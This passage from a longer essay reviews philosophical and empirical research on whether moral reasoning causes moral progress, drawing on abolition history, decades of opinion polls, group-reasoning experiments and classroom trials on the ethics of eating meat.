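The philosophers Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell have the most developed theory of how reasoning could change a whole society's morals. In what they call *consistency reasoning*, people notice that they judge two cases differently even though the cases are alike in every way they consider morally relevant, and they revise the less defensible judgment. In *A Better Ape* (2022), they argue that this reasoning leads towards greater inclusion and equality when people have accurate beliefs and can reason together. For example, someone who learns that women do well in senior jobs loses an excuse for treating them as unfit for those jobs.

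The condition about accurate beliefs matters because people can become consistent by dropping either judgment. A man who objects to eating dogs but eats pigs could become consistent by eating both. Many defenders of slavery answered the campaigners' challenge by insisting that Africans were different in some relevant way. Kumar and Campbell can reply that this was false, and that people who learn the truth will find it harder to defend slavery this way. But Newton had spent years among Africans without drawing the conclusion.

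Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, argue that we have no idea whether moral reasoning causes moral progress. In their terms, reasoning is a *direct* cause if enough people reason their way to better beliefs to change society. It is an *indirect* cause if it changes a few minds and the new beliefs then spread by other means, such as prestige, law or conformity. The doctor who accepted the argument about meat, and whose friends then copied her, is an example of indirect causation. Kumar and Campbell set such cases aside because they expect progress to last longer when people appreciate the reasons for it, so Rehren and Blunden's criticism concerns only direct causes.

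They examine two lines of evidence. The *general line* is meant to show that reasoning often changes people's moral beliefs. For this, Kumar and Campbell rely on three papers about the order in which people read moral dilemmas. In one of them, by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, people judged whether it is acceptable to kill one person to save five. In some scenarios, someone killed him by direct physical contact, such as a push. In others, he died as a side effect, as when someone switches a runaway trolley to another track. People who read about the push first were more likely to judge the two cases alike. Kumar and Campbell think these people saw no relevant difference between the cases and wanted to be consistent.

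Rehren and Blunden reply that other explanations fit the results, and that we may learn little about racism or the position of women from cases about runaway trolleys. The effect was also small. The order of the cases moved the average rating by half a point on a seven-point scale, whereas abolition required people to go from accepting slavery to condemning it. Small effects could add up if people reasoned about an issue often and each change lasted, but Rehren and Blunden know of no studies that measure how often people do this in daily life or how long the changes last. Even if consistency does explain the results, they are slightly awkward for the theory, because people's conclusions depended on which case they read first.

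Proponents of the *specific line* argue that reasoning caused particular historical changes. Kumar and Campbell argue that people's moral beliefs improved after they learned more about slaves, women or gay people. The philosopher Agnes Tam similarly credits the British abolitionists with giving people compelling reasons to redefine British honour. Rehren and Blunden object that we don't have the evidence these causal claims would require.

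One of their objections is that two trends in a population needn't involve the same people. Suppose that over ten years 3,000 of our ten thousand townspeople learn how pigs live on farms, and 3,000 come to think that eating meat is wrong. If there were no connection, we would expect about 900 people to be in both groups. If learning the facts had changed people's minds, we would expect many more, but we can't tell from the totals alone how many people are in both. In most historical cases, we have only rough totals.

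The order of events is often uncertain as well. People may lose their prejudice against a group first, and then become more willing to meet its members and learn about them. Public speeches may come from people joining a movement that is already winning. A third factor may also cause both changes. Growing wealth, for instance, may give people more time to read about strangers and more sympathy for them.

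Even if better information did change people's moral beliefs, it may have worked through their feelings. Rehren and Blunden cite research finding that contact between social groups reduces prejudice mainly by lowering anxiety and increasing empathy, while knowledge seems to matter less. They conclude that the specific line fails for now, because they know of no historical case with the data needed to support it. They are more hopeful about the general line, since researchers could study how people reason in everyday life.

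Most of these objections seem right, but the claim that the evidence shouldn't change our minds at all goes too far. Suppose the probability that information and morals would improve together is 90% if reasoning was at work and 60% if it wasn't. Someone who started out 50% confident that reasoning was at work should become 60% confident after seeing both improve. This is weak evidence, and nobody should base a campaign on it.

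### Why so many countries changed in the same direction

Many countries besides Britain abolished slavery, and countries have moved in a similar direction on many other issues. The philosopher Michael Huemer's examples include war, torture, execution, democracy, women's suffrage and segregation. He calls the trend *liberalism*, by which he means recognising people as moral equals, respecting individual dignity and opposing needless coercion and violence. He argues that cultural explanations would need large coincidences to account for so many changes in so many places. He thinks a better explanation is that liberalism is objectively true and people are gradually discovering this.

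Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, rejects the assumption that we should expect cultures to diverge if there are no moral truths. He explains the trend toward liberalism by two processes, neither of which depends on liberalism being true. Most people dislike being abused for the benefit of those in power, so they demand better treatment when they get the chance. And as societies become richer and less violent, people find it easier to empathise with others.

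The evolution of empathy can't explain all moral change. Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell suggest that people include outsiders in their moral concern when they stop seeing them as threats. Cofnas answers that fear of catching diseases from women doesn't explain why men oppressed them. Men had more power and could ignore what women wanted. Women then fought for better treatment, as colonised people and black Americans did. Self-interest can't explain all moral change either, because concern for animals has grown even though animals can't campaign.

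Countries also influence one another. Cofnas discusses Jeroen Hopster's suggestion that societies which trade and share information will come to share values through social conformity. It would be a remarkable coincidence if fifty countries abolished slavery independently, but if forty-nine of them were following or obeying the first, there is only one case to explain. The actual history falls somewhere between the two, and Huemer's argument is weaker the more copying there was.

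Cofnas concludes that convergence by itself supports neither the existence of objective moral truths nor their absence. This leaves open whether people responded to good arguments. He avoids asking whether people would still have believed in liberalism if it had been false, because many philosophers think that basic moral truths could not have been different. We can still ask whether liberalism would have spread as successfully if the arguments for it had been bad, since arguments can be better or worse. If self-interest explains its spread, it probably would have. Serfs didn't need a good argument to want their freedom, though one might have helped them win over people who weren't serfs.

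The philosopher Hanno Sauer, in *Moral Teleology* (2023), denies that the convergence Huemer seeks to explain took place. He thinks there is strong evidence that cultures have agreed about morality all along. This is easier to accept for general values, such as fairness and loyalty, than for views about who may be enslaved. Sauer still believes in moral progress, which he locates mainly in institutions rather than in individual minds. He argues that the processes by which societies pass on their norms favour improvement. In that respect his theory resembles strong selection, although he also counts new moral insights among the causes of progress.

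Rulers can also spread a norm without persuading anyone. Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, discusses an objection by William Durham, and by Joseph Fracchia and Richard Lewontin, to models in which individuals choose what to copy. The objection is that individuals' preferences don't matter if a ruler can impose a practice on everyone. Cofnas argues that coalitions of the majority in early human groups deliberately imposed rules for the common good. The evidence about that period is uncertain, but there are many later examples of imposed norms. In 1833, for instance, Parliament voted to abolish slavery in Jamaica although the planters there still opposed it.

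If a town's council banned meat, almost everyone there might stop eating it within a week. Their children would grow up without it, and many would come to find it disgusting or wrong. A historian looking only at the children's beliefs would see a great moral change but miss any argument that had persuaded the councillors. Power can make an argument, good or bad, more effective as an indirect cause of moral change, because the argument then needs to convince only a few people.

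### What a single history can establish

Historians can sometimes follow an argument's effect on one person. In 1785 Clarkson, then a student at Cambridge, entered a Latin essay competition on whether it is lawful to enslave people against their will. By his own account, he entered to win the prize, but the material he gathered distressed him so much that he could hardly sleep. After winning, he concluded that if the essay was true, somebody ought to put an end to the trade. Two years later he helped to found the committee. He learned the facts, reflected on them and then changed his mind, a sequence that historians can trace for almost none of the petitioners. He recalled these events years later, but his decades of work for the cause make his account believable.

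A history can also rule out simple theories. If the ban of 1807 was costly, Britain didn't impose it to make money. Something besides the content of the Golden Rule must have changed in the 1780s if the rule was already ancient. Comparing places also helps. The same rule apparently moved more people in Britain than in the American South, but the two places differed in wealth, religion and politics as well as in how much their people had to lose, and there are too few such cases to separate these causes. Most importantly, nobody can repeat the petition campaign of 1788 with worse pamphlets to see how many people would still sign.

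## Decades of opinion polls: does the side with widely accepted arguments gain ground?

Pollsters have asked the same moral questions for decades, on dozens of issues, so researchers can check whether opinions supported by a certain kind of argument gain ground faster than others. In *Group differences in broadness of values may drive dynamics of public opinion*, Eriksson and Strimling (2015) proposed that an argument succeeds if it appeals to its audience's values. Together with Irina Vartanova and others, they developed this idea into the *moral argument theory*.

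### Four assumptions and a formula

The theory assumes that people often hear arguments about moral issues, from each other or in the media, and that nearly everyone, liberal or conservative, thinks harm, violence, fairness and liberty matter morally, while loyalty, authority and purity matter mainly to conservatives. Psychologists call arguments based on the first group of concerns *individualizing* and those based on the second *binding*. The theory also assumes that people on both sides agree about which arguments fit which opinion, and that an argument is more likely to change someone's mind if they consider that kind of argument relevant.

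If all this is true, the opinion that is easier to defend with individualizing arguments should slowly gain ground. Its *argument advantage* measures how much easier it is to defend. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2022), in *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions?*, asked people for their own answer to a question, such as whether the law should forbid prayer in state schools. They then showed them one argument of each kind and asked which ones justified their answer, and which ones someone with the opposite answer would choose. For each person, the argument advantage of "yes" is

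(individualizing kinds that fit "yes")/4 − (individualizing kinds that fit "no")/4

The four kinds of argument are harm, violence, fairness and liberty. If a person thinks, for example, that harm and fairness support "yes" and that liberty supports "no", the advantage of "yes" is 2/4 − 1/4 = 0.25. The researchers average these scores over everyone who judged the question. Scores can range from −1 to 1, but the averages for 27 questions from American election surveys ranged only from −0.24 to 0.28, because most moral issues have respectable arguments on both sides.

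People mostly don't claim all the good arguments for their own side. Scores from liberals and conservatives had a correlation of 0.92. *Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions* extended the comparison to the United Kingdom, Israel and Brazil, where the answers were also very similar.

### Why conservatives follow

*Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) sets out a simple model of how the change happens. Suppose half of our town is liberal and half conservative, and half of each group holds the opinion with the argument advantage. Once a year, everyone hears an argument from a randomly chosen neighbour. If the neighbour disagrees, a conservative has a 20% chance of switching, whichever opinion they hold. A liberal also has a 20% chance of switching to the advantaged opinion, but only a 10% chance of switching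 away from it.

If *l* and *c* are the shares of liberals and conservatives who hold the advantaged opinion, and *m* is its share in the whole town, the yearly changes are

Δl = 0.2(1 − l)m − 0.1l(1 − m)

Δc = 0.2(m − c)

In the first year, the share holding the advantaged opinion rises by 2.5 percentage points among liberals and stays the same among conservatives, who switch in equal numbers each way. After that, conservatives hear the advantaged opinion more often than its rival, because more liberals hold it. After ten years, 69% of liberals and 57% of conservatives hold it. After twenty years, 80% and 69% do, so the conservatives are about ten years behind.

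The liberals in this model have a content bias. The conservatives listen to arguments too, but the second equation would be the same if each of them copied a random neighbour one year in five. The argument advantage affects them only indirectly, by changing how many of their neighbours hold each view.

Strimling, Vartanova and colleagues also point out in *Trends in public opinion* that opinion in the model moves because liberals reject some kinds of argument. If everyone gave equal weight to all kinds, the town would stay at 50%. By the same mathematics, if one group accepted only arguments about purity and everyone else accepted all kinds, the whole town would drift towards the positions that purity arguments support.

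### Polls in the United States

The first large test used the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans about their opinions since 1972. Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development* reports that the researchers studied 74 issues. Support for gay rights grew quickly. Supporters of same-sex marriage appeal to fairness, while opponents appeal mostly to authority and purity. Opinion moved more slowly on euthanasia and on banning pornography, where both sides have strong arguments. Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, report that support from individualizing arguments, such as those about fairness, explained more than half of the variation in how fast opinions changed over 44 years, while support from binding arguments, such as those about authority and purity, explained little.

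This is an impressive result for such a simple measure, but the researchers measured the arguments after most of the change had happened. People may find it easier to see that fairness supports a view once the view is widely accepted. If pollsters had asked Americans in 1973 which arguments fit the acceptance of homosexuality, fewer might have chosen fairness.

A forecast avoids part of this problem. In *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022) published predictions for 102 issues before the release of the next survey, which covered 60 of them. The theory gave the right direction of change for 68% of these 60 issues, and its typical error was 5.4 percentage points, compared with 5.7 for a forecast of no change. This narrowly met the standard for success that the researchers had set in advance.

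The pandemic forced the survey's pollsters to replace home interviews with an online questionnaire, and the response rate fell from 60% to 17%. Opinions about the police, racism and people who advocate military coups also shifted sharply after the murder of George Floyd and the attack on the Capitol. Without the 14 questions related to these events, the theory correctly predicted the direction of change 76% of the time, but the researchers decided to exclude them only after seeing the results.

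Extending each issue's past trend did exactly as well as the theory on the full set of questions. This matters because past changes in opinion may have influenced which arguments people think fit. If so, the argument scores would contain information about past trends and could predict later changes even if arguments had no effect. The theory did beat the trends with the 14 questions excluded, which is some evidence against this explanation.

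### Do people who talk more change more?

If arguments change opinions, people who often discuss politics should have moved further than others. Strimling told the magazine Nautilus that effective arguments move public opinion only if people are discussing the question. Eriksson and colleagues tested this prediction with 81 issues and 4,395 people from the General Social Survey, and with 27 issues and 17,653 people from the American National Election Studies. They left out issues on which neither side had a clear argument advantage.

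Liberals who discussed politics more often were more likely to hold the advantaged opinion, and the effect was the same in both surveys. Each increase of one standard deviation in how often they discussed politics multiplied the odds of holding that opinion by 1.13, which would raise its share from 60% to about 63%. The effect was larger on issues where the argument advantage was larger. This is the most informative part of the result, because a general tendency for talkative liberals to be more liberal wouldn't obviously produce it.

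The General Social Survey showed no clear effect among conservatives. In the election surveys, conservatives who talked more were slightly *less* likely to hold the advantaged opinion, and the effect was about half as large as the one among liberals. This is consistent with the model if talkative conservatives mostly talk to each other. But we would also expect it if frequent discussion simply made people somewhat more typical of their own side.

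The analysis controlled for education, age, gender, ethnicity and how much news people followed. But the data didn't include which issues people discussed, and they covered how often each person talked about politics at the time of the survey, not at any other time. Caring a lot about gay rights may lead someone to talk about politics more, in which case the opinion explains the talking.

### Thirty-three issues around the world

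Strimling and colleagues then tested the theory on 33 issues, using surveys from 94 societies. They asked 965 people in Greece and the United States which arguments fit each opinion, and people in the two countries gave almost identical answers. The scoring differed from that of the earlier studies, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

The main analysis was preregistered. The correlation between argument advantage and change in opinion was 0.87 for ten issues in one set of surveys and 0.54 for fifteen issues in another. Across all the data it was 0.63, so argument advantage accounted for about 40% of the variation. Opinions that binding arguments favoured tended to lose ground. The effect of argument advantage was stronger in societies where people rely more on individualizing arguments, as the model implies.

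The table shows some successes and some failures. The last column gives the number by which the odds of holding the opinion were multiplied over ten years, so anything above 1 means the opinion became more popular.

| Opinion | Argument advantage | Change in odds over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality can be justified | 0.57 | × 1.90 |
| Legal immigrants should have the same rights as citizens | 0.47 | × 0.79 |
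| Divorce can be justified | 0.44 | × 1.43 |
| Prostitution can be justified | 0.33 | × 1.28 |
| Taking soft drugs can be justified | 0.23 | × 1.70 |
| Parents beating their children can be justified | −0.28 | × 1.15 |
| People should follow traditional gender roles | −0.45 | × 0.68 |

The prediction failed most clearly for immigrant rights, which lost support despite having one of the largest argument advantages. The paper suggests that people reacted to growing numbers of migrants and worried about the economic and social consequences. That may be true, but such explanations are easy to find after a prediction has failed. Acceptance of beating children also moved in the opposite direction from the one predicted.

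By our count of the published results, opinion moved in the predicted direction on 19 of the 33 issues. Most of the issues where it didn't had small argument advantages, for which the theory predicts little change. Where either side had an advantage of at least 0.2, opinion moved as predicted on 15 of 19 issues.

Sex, marriage and family life account for 14 of the 19 successes, and several of these issues appear more than once in slightly different words, so the 33 issues are not 33 independent tests. If religious authority over private life had weakened around the world for some other reason, many of the same opinions would have moved together, and liberty and fairness would have supported most of them.

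### An experiment on 375 people

Polls can't show whether a particular argument changed anyone's mind. Jansson and Strimling asked Americans how much they agreed with nine moral positions, on a scale from −100 to 100. A week later they asked again. One group first read a short individualizing argument for each position, another read a binding argument for each, and a control group read nothing. They removed people who failed attention checks, which left 375.

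Liberals who read individualizing arguments moved an average of 5.6 points towards the positions, and conservatives who read them moved 5.7. Binding arguments moved conservatives 4.5 points towards the positions and liberals 5.5 points away. Both control groups also moved away, by a little over three points, so liberals who read binding arguments did not clearly differ from those who read nothing. The arguments that worked moved people about half a standard deviation (0.44 to 0.54) relative to the control group.

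The positions included some that conservatives tend to favour, such as banning pornography and keeping up military spending. This helps separate the kind of argument from the political side that usually makes it. But the results are averages over all nine positions, because those for single positions were too noisy to interpret. People also gave their opinions straight after reading the arguments, so we don't know whether the changes lasted a month.

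The binding arguments may also have differed from the others in quality as well as kind. The binding argument for universal healthcare was that it would purify America of infectious diseases spread by uninsured people. A liberal who rejected this may have thought purity irrelevant, or may have thought the argument was bad. Conservatives did respond to the binding arguments overall, so those arguments can't all have been bad, but the experiment didn't compare good and bad arguments of the same kind.

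### Other explanations

Older people die and younger people with different views replace them, so opinion could change without anyone changing their mind. Jansson and Strimling say that American opinion has changed too fast for this to explain it. If people are adults for about sixty years, roughly a sixth of adults are replaced each decade. At the worldwide rate in the table, acceptance of homosexuality would go from 30% to 45% in ten years. For replacement alone to produce this rise, acceptance would have to be about 90 percentage points higher among the new adults than among those who died, which is hardly possible. Acceptance of abortion grew more slowly, at a rate that would take it from 30% to 35% in ten years, and a gap of about 30 points would be enough for that. So replacement can't explain the fastest changes, but it could explain many of the slower ones.

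Growing wealth is another possible explanation. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that people who grow up secure care less about economic stability and more about self-expression and individual rights. Strimling and colleagues object that nobody has used this idea to predict why some norms change faster than others. This is a fair objection to wealth as a complete explanation, but Inglehart's idea is compatible with theirs. Wealth might increase the number of people who care mainly about individualizing arguments, and these arguments would then determine which opinions gain most. Their theory would then be right about which opinions win but wrong that the process needs no outside cause.

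The media are partly a rival explanation and partly a way for arguments to reach people. A newspaper column about fairness fits the theory, but a popular comedy with a likeable gay couple might change as many minds without an argument, and researchers can't separate the two effects using the surveys.

Laws and court rulings can also move opinion. Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson treat them as temporary shocks, whose effects should matter less over the decades than the steady influence of arguments. This seems doubtful for a law that stays in force, because children grow up with it. But it is hard to explain by laws alone why opinion changed so similarly in countries with different legal systems, though governments do copy each other's laws, and international organisations encourage them to.

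Argument advantage predicts the differences between issues better than any of these rivals. That is good evidence that arguments, or something closely connected with them, have influenced which moral opinions spread, but weaker evidence that people changed their minds because they heard the arguments.

### Accepted arguments and sound arguments

Even if the theory is entirely right, the better-supported opinions did not necessarily win. *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war* explicitly assumes that people respond only to arguments that they value. Jansson, in the Institute for Futures Studies' *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate*, compares our values to filters that let some arguments through. An argument can get through such a filter because it is about harm, even if no harm occurs.

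Suppose many people came to believe, falsely, that children suffer when gay couples raise them. More people would then cite harm as a reason to oppose gay marriage, and the argument advantage of supporting it would shrink. According to the theory, support would grow more slowly or even fall. The false argument would have the same effect as a true one for as long as people believed it.

Argument advantage can still depend partly on the facts, but only through what people believe. If researchers showed that the children were doing well, and people believed them, fewer people would think the harm argument applied. The studies measured these beliefs but didn't check whether they were true.

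In this theory, argument selects which moral views spread, but whether it favours sound arguments is a separate moral question. A liberal might say that purity is irrelevant to whether two men should marry, so people who ignore it are reasoning well. A conservative might say that loyalty and authority are real moral considerations, and that public opinion is drifting because many people fail to see them. Both could accept all the data in these studies.

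### Fifteen million books

The economist Michael Jetter reached a less optimistic conclusion by counting morally universal language in 15 million books published between 1800 and 2000 in American and British English, French, Spanish, German and Italian. It declined markedly in all of them, and he found the same pattern in Chinese, Russian and Hebrew books. Words related to reason tended to appear with universal moral language, but they were even more strongly associated with the moral language of communities. In the abstract, reproduced in New Savanna's *On the post-Enlightenment evolution of moral universalism* (2025), Jetter concludes that his results cast doubt on the idea that moral universalism is expanding and that reason drives the expansion.

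Words in books are an indirect measure of what people believe. Authors may stop arguing for a principle because everyone accepts it, just as few books published today argue against the slave trade. The kinds of books published have also changed. Earlier research cited in the blog found that the vocabulary of about 3,000 nineteenth-century British novels shifted from abstract to concrete words. A novelist who describes a starving child in detail may use less universal moral language than one who writes about the duties of mankind, without caring any less. Most of Jetter's period also came before the polls began, so moral universalism could have declined for most of those two centuries and then recovered.

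Jetter's results may not conflict with the polls. Most of the opinions that gained ground in the polls concern how much freedom people should have within their own society, and a country can become more tolerant of its gay citizens without caring more about foreigners. The poll question about immigrants comes closest to measuring moral concern for outsiders, and on that question opinion moved against the side with the argument advantage.

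## Experiments with people: when good arguments win and when they do not

Unlike pollsters, experimenters can choose whether people hear a good argument or a bad one, and then see whether they change their minds. Many such experiments test the theory in Mercier and Sperber's *Why do humans reason?* (2011) that reasoning evolved mainly for making arguments and judging other people's. Mercier and Sperber reject the traditional view that it mainly helps each person think better alone.

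They start from the idea that a listener can learn a lot from other people but may also come to believe something false. If she trusts the speaker, she can accept the claim. If she doesn't, the speaker can offer premises she already believes and show that it would be inconsistent to accept them and reject the conclusion. The speaker can then persuade a wary listener, and she can learn from someone she had no reason to trust.

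The theory predicts that people will be one-sided when they make arguments, since a speaker who wants to convince someone needs reasons for her own view. They should be more demanding when they judge other people's arguments. People who reason alone should therefore often do badly, because nobody is there to object, and people who disagree should do better when they reason together. The claim about what reasoning evolved for is hard to test, but the predictions about groups are easy to test, and the results matter here even if that claim is wrong.

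### Puzzles with a provable answer

In the Wason selection task, people see four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Many people pick E and 4, but the 4 can't break the rule whatever letter is on its back.

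About 10% of people solve this problem alone, but about 80% got it right in small groups. Mercier and Sperber call the usual pattern "truth wins", meaning that once one person understands such a problem, she can convince the rest. In six studies, Mercier, Trouche and colleagues found that most people, including specialists, underestimated how much discussion helps (*Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*).

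*Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014) tested whether the groups just followed whoever sounded most confident. The researchers gave 42 students in Paris puzzles such as this one: if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, how much does the ball cost? Most people say 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. After answering, each student read an earlier participant's argument, with no sign of how confident that person was. Students with a wrong answer switched in 18 of the 40 cases where they read an argument for the right one. Students with the right answer read an argument for a wrong one in 35 cases, and none of them switched.

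The most useful result came from another puzzle. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? Most people say we can't tell, because we don't know whether Linda is married. But the answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried, and if she is unmarried, Paul is looking at her.

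Of 50 people who got this wrong, 21 (42%) switched after reading an argument for each answer. The researchers then showed other people the same two arguments but asked whether a married person was looking at another *married* person. For that question, "we can't tell" is correct, and the argument for "yes" is no longer sound. One of 26 people was persuaded by it. We wanted a comparison like this for the town, where one group would hear a good argument against meat and another would hear about gorillas. In this experiment, the argument's wording stayed the same while its soundness changed, and the share of people it persuaded fell from 42% to 4%.

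Discussion had a larger effect than reading. Among 87 Swiss students, 22% solved the marriage puzzle alone and 63% did after talking in groups of three to five. All 11 groups in which somebody started with the right answer adopted it, although in four of them someone else had been more confident. (The researchers left out a twelfth group, which rejected the right answer because widowers might be neither "married" nor "not married".) Afterwards, only 39% could solve two similar puzzles alone, so some students had probably gone along with their group without fully understanding the argument.

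Discussion doesn't always help. Mercier and Sperber note that when everyone in a group already agrees, members hear new reasons for their view and no objections, so their opinions harden. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation*, groups do best when their members have a common goal but disagree about something. That disagreement is missing in a town where vegetarians talk only to vegetarians and farmers only to farmers.

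### Can an argument survive retelling?

For an argument to spread through a population, the people it convinces must be able to convince others. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017), in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, tested this with 226 first-year students in Lyon, in 12 groups of 11 to 25. Everyone first worked on puzzles alone. Students in six groups then discussed the puzzles, but only with those sitting nearby, while students in the other six could look at their neighbours' answers but not speak.

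In the groups that talked, the right answer spread from neighbour to neighbour, even when only two of 14 students or three of 24 had it at the start. In the silent groups, seeing other people's answers didn't speed up progress on either puzzle. In one talking group, nobody had the right answer at the start of the discussion or at the end.

Retelling usually damages what people pass on. In the 1930s the psychologist Frederic Bartlett had people pass arguments along a transmission chain, and after a few steps almost nothing of the arguments was left. But his participants had to memorise long arguments that didn't matter to them. Claidière and colleagues asked 423 people online to use an argument rather than memorise it. Each person answered the marriage puzzle, read an earlier participant's argument for the right answer, and then wrote an argument for their own final answer. After eight generations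 of participants, the arguments were as convincing as at the start.

This result is less impressive than it sounds, because at each step the researchers chose to pass on a complete and correct argument from someone who had started with the wrong answer. The experiment shows that people who understand an argument can restate it without making it weaker, but not that the argument would survive if everyone passed on their own version.

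There is better evidence that people repair arguments. In a follow-up, some participants read only a fragment of an argument, such as a remark that Linda's marital status didn't matter. Fragments convinced 22% of those who had been wrong, while a full argument convinced 50%. But of the 26 people convinced by a fragment, 18 then wrote out the complete reasoning. They had rebuilt the argument, as people do in Sperber's theory of attraction, and improved it.

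Claidière and colleagues also tested copying. They told some people that 45 out of 50 earlier participants had given the right answer, and none of them changed their mind. This is hard to reconcile with a strong conformist bias, though people who feel sure of the answer to a puzzle may not care what strangers wrote. Authority had more effect, as 39% of those who had been wrong accepted the right answer when the experimenters themselves announced it. When the experimenters also gave an argument, 78% accepted it.

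But the experimenters' authority did little to spread the answer further. Of the 22 people who took the experimenters' word for it, only seven could give a proper argument, and none mentioned where they had got the answer. When the researchers told new participants that someone else had said "the experimenters told us that was the right answer", only four out of 28 switched. If the town's doctor gave up meat without saying why, her friends might follow her, but they would have little to tell their own friends. However, people do talk about those they admire, and everyone in town would see the friends' new diet.

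### Strong and weak moral arguments

The puzzles are easy to settle because both sides already accept everything needed to prove the answer. People who disagree about morality often lack that common ground, but we can still ask whether people tell better moral arguments from worse ones.

In a 1979 study by Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, described by Mercier and Sperber, students listened to arguments for requiring everyone to pass a comprehensive exam in their final year. Some heard strong arguments, such as data showing that graduate schools preferred applicants who had passed one. Others heard weak ones, such as a graduate student's remark that he and his friends had to take these exams, so undergraduates should too. The strong arguments worked much better than the weak ones among students who would have to take the exam. Argument quality mattered most to these students, who had a reason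 to think about what they heard.

Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene (2012), in *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, tried a much harder case. Their participants read about an adult brother and sister who have sex once, in secret, with contraception. When Haidt used this story, many people kept condemning the pair after running out of reasons to do so. Some of Paxton's participants read a weak defence, that the act added to the love in the world, and others read a stronger one, that we evolved to find incest disgusting because it leads to unhealthy children, so disgust is a poor guide when no child can result. The stronger argument was more persuasive, but only when people had to take extra time before answering.

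If this result holds generally, the soundness of a moral argument may affect its spread in a philosophy seminar but have little effect in a quick exchange at dinner. But this was one experiment with one very unusual story. The researchers also had to decide for themselves which argument was stronger, and a defender of tradition might think both were bad.

People also differ in what they count as a reason. Writing for the social psychology organisation SPSP, Andrew Luttrell describes an experiment with hundreds of Americans who wanted to legalise marijuana. Half read a moral essay arguing that legalisation would unfairly harm marginalised groups, and half read a practical essay arguing that it would be expensive and hard to regulate. The essays were equally convincing on average. But the more someone saw legalisation as a moral issue, the less the practical essay moved them, and people who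 held their view for moral reasons found the moral essay more persuasive than the practical one. Argument could still persuade them if it addressed the reasons they actually had, as the moral argument theory would lead us to expect.

### What students said and what they bought

We know more about arguments against meat than about most moral arguments, because researchers have tracked what students bought to eat after discussing the subject in class. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer enrolled 1,332 students in four philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside. Half the discussion sections read an article in which the philosopher James Rachels argues that the pleasure of eating meat can't justify the suffering of animals on factory farms. The other half read an article by Singer on giving to charity.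 Each section then discussed its topic for 50 minutes. Cokelet and Singer expected students to buy less meat, while Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change in what they bought.

In an anonymous questionnaire about a week later, 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of those who had studied charity. The researchers also had campus receipts for 495 students. Contrary to Schwitzgebel's expectation, the meat group's purchases changed. Among purchases of at least $4.99, which were more likely to be meals, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group, a drop of about one meat purchase in eight, and stayed at 52% in the charity group.

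The same trial also measured meal choices with $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant with prominent vegan dishes. In both groups, only 10% of the students who used a voucher chose a meal without meat or fish. But so few students used the vouchers that a difference of up to about six percentage points could have gone undetected.

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, repeated the experiment with 730 students, all of whom studied the ethics of eating meat. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%. The share of purchases containing meat fell from 51% to 42% among the 113 students whose receipts were available, and stayed constant among 226 students who hadn't taken the classes. The opinion result is weaker because there was no untaught group to compare it with, and because students may have guessed what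 their teachers hoped to hear. They had less reason to please anyone when they bought lunch, so this second problem affects the purchase result less.

In the first trial, something other than the argument might have changed students' opinions, because all the teaching assistants who taught the meat sections were vegetarians and students could also watch a film with footage from factory farms. In the second trial, half the sections saw the film and half didn't, and it made no detectable difference to their opinions, though it may have made some difference to what they bought. Students whose teaching assistants said they ate meat themselves also became more critical of eating it. So neither the film nor a vegetarian teacher was necessary to change opinions.

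The trials still showed signs of social influence. In the first, agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical ranged from 27% among one assistant's students to 59% among another's, although they had all read the same article. In the second, the students could pledge anonymously to avoid factory-farmed meat for a day. Overall, 39% did, but the rate ranged from 5% in one section to 79% in another. One assistant saw a student stand up and announce that they would pledge, which seemed to encourage others.

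Neither trial included a group that studied a bad argument against meat. A friendly fifty-minute discussion about gorillas might have had no effect, or it might have made students think about animals and buy a little less meat. We can say that teaching the argument changed what students thought and bought, but without such a comparison group we can't say how much this depended on the argument being good.

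We also don't know how long the change lasts. In the first trial it seemed to last at least several weeks, and the pandemic stopped the researchers from following the second group for longer. They describe a similar experiment by Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante, who taught economics students about the effects of meat on the climate and on health. The share of the students' meals that contained meat dropped from about 58% to 54%, then gradually returned to about its old level by the end of the academic year.

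### Giving to charity, and the habits of ethicists

Singer's article on charity argues that it is wrong to spend hundreds of dollars on luxuries when the money could save a child's life. The students who studied it in the first Riverside trial were no more likely than the others to condemn luxury, and they were less inclined to say that they planned to avoid it, with an average answer of −0.33 on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with 0.04 in the meat group. Perhaps they resented the challenge. They may also have understood better than the others how much they would have to give up, since Singer counts $200 a month on restaurant meals as a luxury.

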